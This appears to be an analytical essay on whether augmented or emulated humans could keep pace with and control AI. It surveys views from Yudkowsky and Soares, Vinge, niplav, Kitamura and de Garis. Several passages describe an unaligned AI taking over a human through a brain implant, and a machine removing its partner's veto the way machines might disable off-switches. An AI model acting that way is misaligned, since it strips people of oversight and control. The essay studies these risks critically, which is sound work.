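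In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, part of the online material for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares reject the hope that augmented humans could keep up. They compare augmented people with cyborg horses built in 1908 to compete with the Model T. A cyborg horse as fast as a racing car is possible in principle, but the technology to build one would arrive long after racing cars, even if engineers had started work on the horse twenty years before the first mass-produced car.

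Vinge would object to the analogy's assumption that minds are like vehicles. Horses were a poor starting point for a fast vehicle, but human brains are the best general intelligences anyone has had to work with. Yudkowsky and Soares have a more specific argument about implants. People already get information from the internet through screens, which their eyes read well. To do better, an implant would have to connect new knowledge to a person's existing beliefs and skills, but scientists cannot write to these directly because they do not know how the brain stores them.

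They add that a partial discovery might help AI instead. If neuroscientists began to work out how the brain represents ideas, AI researchers might use the result in machines before anyone could use it in people. This is a general problem for the claim that every advance is available to both humans and AI. Even if an advance becomes available to both on the same day, a company can put it into software within weeks, while a medical trial takes years.

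### Who is in charge of the pair?

Even if these obstacles disappeared and some people did keep pace, whether they were in control would depend on what happened when the brain and the machine disagreed. The person would be in control if the machine had to wait for the brain, but waiting would make the pair slow. Letting the machine go ahead without the brain would make the pair fast but take away the person's control.

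Musk hopes that people will not feel separate from the AI they merge with. In an account by the writer Tim Urban, which niplav quotes, the AI would become another layer of the mind, and disagreeing with it would feel like arguing with oneself. That might make merging with the AI pleasant, but feeling that one made a decision does not prove that one did. People already feel that they chose a product freely after an advertisement has persuaded them to buy it.

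A machine that can write to the brain could influence a person much more than an advertiser can. niplav warns that an unaligned AI system with this access might take over the person and use them to run more copies of itself. Human brains evolved amid verbal deception but were never exposed to direct interference with their neurons. Limiting the implant to reading from the brain would remove this particular danger but also much of the benefit, because the person would still have to receive the machine's answers through their eyes and ears.

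A machine pursuing a goal that its human partner might veto would also have a reason to remove that veto, just as other machines would have a reason to disable their off-switches. niplav concludes that merging does not make a machine aligned. Merging is safe if the machine already shares the person's goals, but otherwise it makes the machine more dangerous.

Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, tries to express the limit mathematically. He assumes that a decision counts as a person's own consent only if the crucial steps take place in that person's brain. A machine can prepare the decision, but the brain still has to process whatever passes between them, and its natural capacity limits how much it can process. Improving the machine therefore makes the pair more intelligent without increasing how much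 the person can consent to. Kitamura expects that once AI passes that limit, people who want to keep up will add organoids to enlarge the brain itself.

The result follows almost directly from the assumption, and the organoids show how much depends on that assumption. Kitamura counts the new tissue as part of the person's brain when he measures consent, but he also accepts that adding a lot of it might change who the person is. If it does, the decision may no longer belong to the person who agreed to the operation. His model is still useful because it distinguishes being part of a powerful system from understanding what the system does.

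McConaghy would avoid the limit by replacing the brain, and tells his audience that at every stage "it's all still you". Identity might survive such a gradual change, as it survives growing up, but a child's values often change along the way, and the child cannot make the adult keep them. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge asked what fellow-feeling a mind that grows without limit could have, looking back, for the person it used to be.

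An enhanced person who could edit their own mind might lose their original goals, just as a machine that rewrites itself might. Idealised agents judge every change by their present goal, but people rarely have one clear goal. niplav doubts that the brain stores a person's deepest values separately from their habits and plans. Somebody who wanted to think more clearly might remove a fear of hurting others, find life easier without it, and see no reason to restore the fear.

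The enhanced person would also face their own control problem. Yampolskiy quotes a version in which an AI system hesitates to switch on a more powerful one because it might lose control of the new system. People deciding whether to create a more intelligent version of themselves would have the same reason to hesitate.

The forum post *Biological superintelligence* claims that enhanced or emulated people would avoid the control problem entirely, since they would be human. At most, this is true for the people who are enhanced. Everyone else would still live alongside a superintelligence that they might be unable to stop, despite its human origins.

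Kurzweil avoids this conclusion by widening the meaning of "human". He argues that all machine intelligence comes from human intelligence, so the rise of the machines is the next step of a single human and technological civilisation. Some people may reasonably welcome that future, but it could arrive without anyone alive today being able to correct or stop the machines, so it would not be human control in the sense that matters here.

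### Who would be enhanced?

The first superhuman people would probably be few. Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification would be the safer route, but an early reader warned him that it could create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that evolution has given people a deadly attitude to competition. A machine built from scratch might lack that attitude and so could be kinder than an enhanced person, contrary to the usual assumption that a mind of human origin is safer. Nobody yet knows which would be safer, because a human mind also brings sympathy, and a new machine might lack both traits.

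A small enhanced group could become a tyranny even if its members started without malice. They would make better investments, weapons and arguments than anyone else. They could use these advantages to pay for the next upgrade, and might sincerely believe they knew what was best for others. niplav fears that they could become "drunk with power". Ordinary tyrants eventually die, and until then they depend on soldiers, officials and taxpayers who can stop cooperating. An enhanced ruler with machines for soldiers would depend on far fewer people, and an emulated one might not die.

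Wide access would reduce this danger, but people might feel pressure to accept implants. Erler and Müller are most concerned about the armed forces, where soldiers have to obey orders and both the American and Chinese militaries have reportedly considered brain interfaces. They expect civilians to face less pressure to have surgery for the foreseeable future. That pressure could grow if colleagues with implants did the same job much faster. D. Scott Phoenix told the TED conference in 2026 that people would resist brain chips for a while, as they did smartphones, and then give in.

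De Garis expected the disagreement to end in war. He divided humanity into Cosmists, who want to build artilects (his word for godlike machines), and Terrans, who want to prevent it because the machines might exterminate people. A third group, whom he called Cyborgs or Cyborgists, want to become artilects themselves by adding components to their brains. Some of them argue that the quarrel would end if everyone did this, because there would be no separate machines to fear.

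De Garis thought the Terrans would reject this. He estimated that a future handheld computer could process a trillion trillion times as much as a human brain. If somebody added one to their brain, almost none of the resulting mind would be biological, so Terrans would see little difference between that person and an artilect. They would also be horrified to see their own children turn into something alien. The more Cyborgs they met in daily life, the sooner they would feel they had to strike before it was too late. De Garis predicted that the Cosmists would expect the attack and prepare for it, and that billions of people would die.

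His evidence for the war is weak. He extended a graph of deaths in major wars from Napoleon to the Second World War, but past death tolls don't indicate whether there will be another major war or what it would be fought over. He also reported that his audiences split roughly evenly on whether to build artilects, but people who attend a talk on the subject are not a representative sample of humanity. His account of the Terrans' motive is more convincing. Augmentation can reassure only people who expect to be augmented, and those who refuse it on principle would have as much to fear from people with superhuman abilities as from superhuman machines.

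### Holding AI back meanwhile

Yudkowsky and Soares still want people to become more intelligent. They hope that smarter people could find a way out of the danger, for example by solving open problems in alignment. These people would not have to match a superintelligence, because the plan depends on somebody stopping AI research before anyone builds one.

*Biological superintelligence* also makes its claim on the condition that enhanced or emulated people arrive before AI reaches the human level. A commenter replied that neither emulation nor good brain extensions seem likely to come first, and that altering embryos would probably take too long. One proposed answer is to use today's AI to speed up the biology. That would help only if it sped up the biology more than it sped up AI research, and software is easier to accelerate.

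A person whose brain was emulated at high speed might do years of alignment research in a few months, and would probably share more human values than a machine trained from scratch. But what researchers learned about the brain while developing emulation could also help others build an AI that doesn't emulate a person. A pause that covered only conventional AI would still allow AI to be developed this way.

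Brain interfaces might also contribute to a pause. *We have to Upgrade* suggests that American and Chinese leaders could use them to verify each other's honesty about an AI treaty. This would make cheating easier to detect, but no existing device can reliably tell whether someone is lying, and leaders would have to let a machine read their minds. A government with such a device could also use it on its own citizens.

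Like Yudkowsky and Soares, McConaghy wants enhanced people, but the two plans contradict each other. McConaghy wants to accelerate brain interfaces because he thinks nobody can slow AI down. Yudkowsky and Soares think brain interfaces will not keep pace unless AI development slows. The evidence on speed favours Yudkowsky and Soares, since implants are still slower than keyboards, while AI systems already help build their successors.

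The pause would have to be long, because a child born with enhanced genes in 2030 would not finish scientific training until the 2050s. Intelligence also helps people build AI, as niplav notes, so a smarter generation would not necessarily be more careful. If the pause broke down after 25 years, some of the most gifted of that generation might build the superintelligence.
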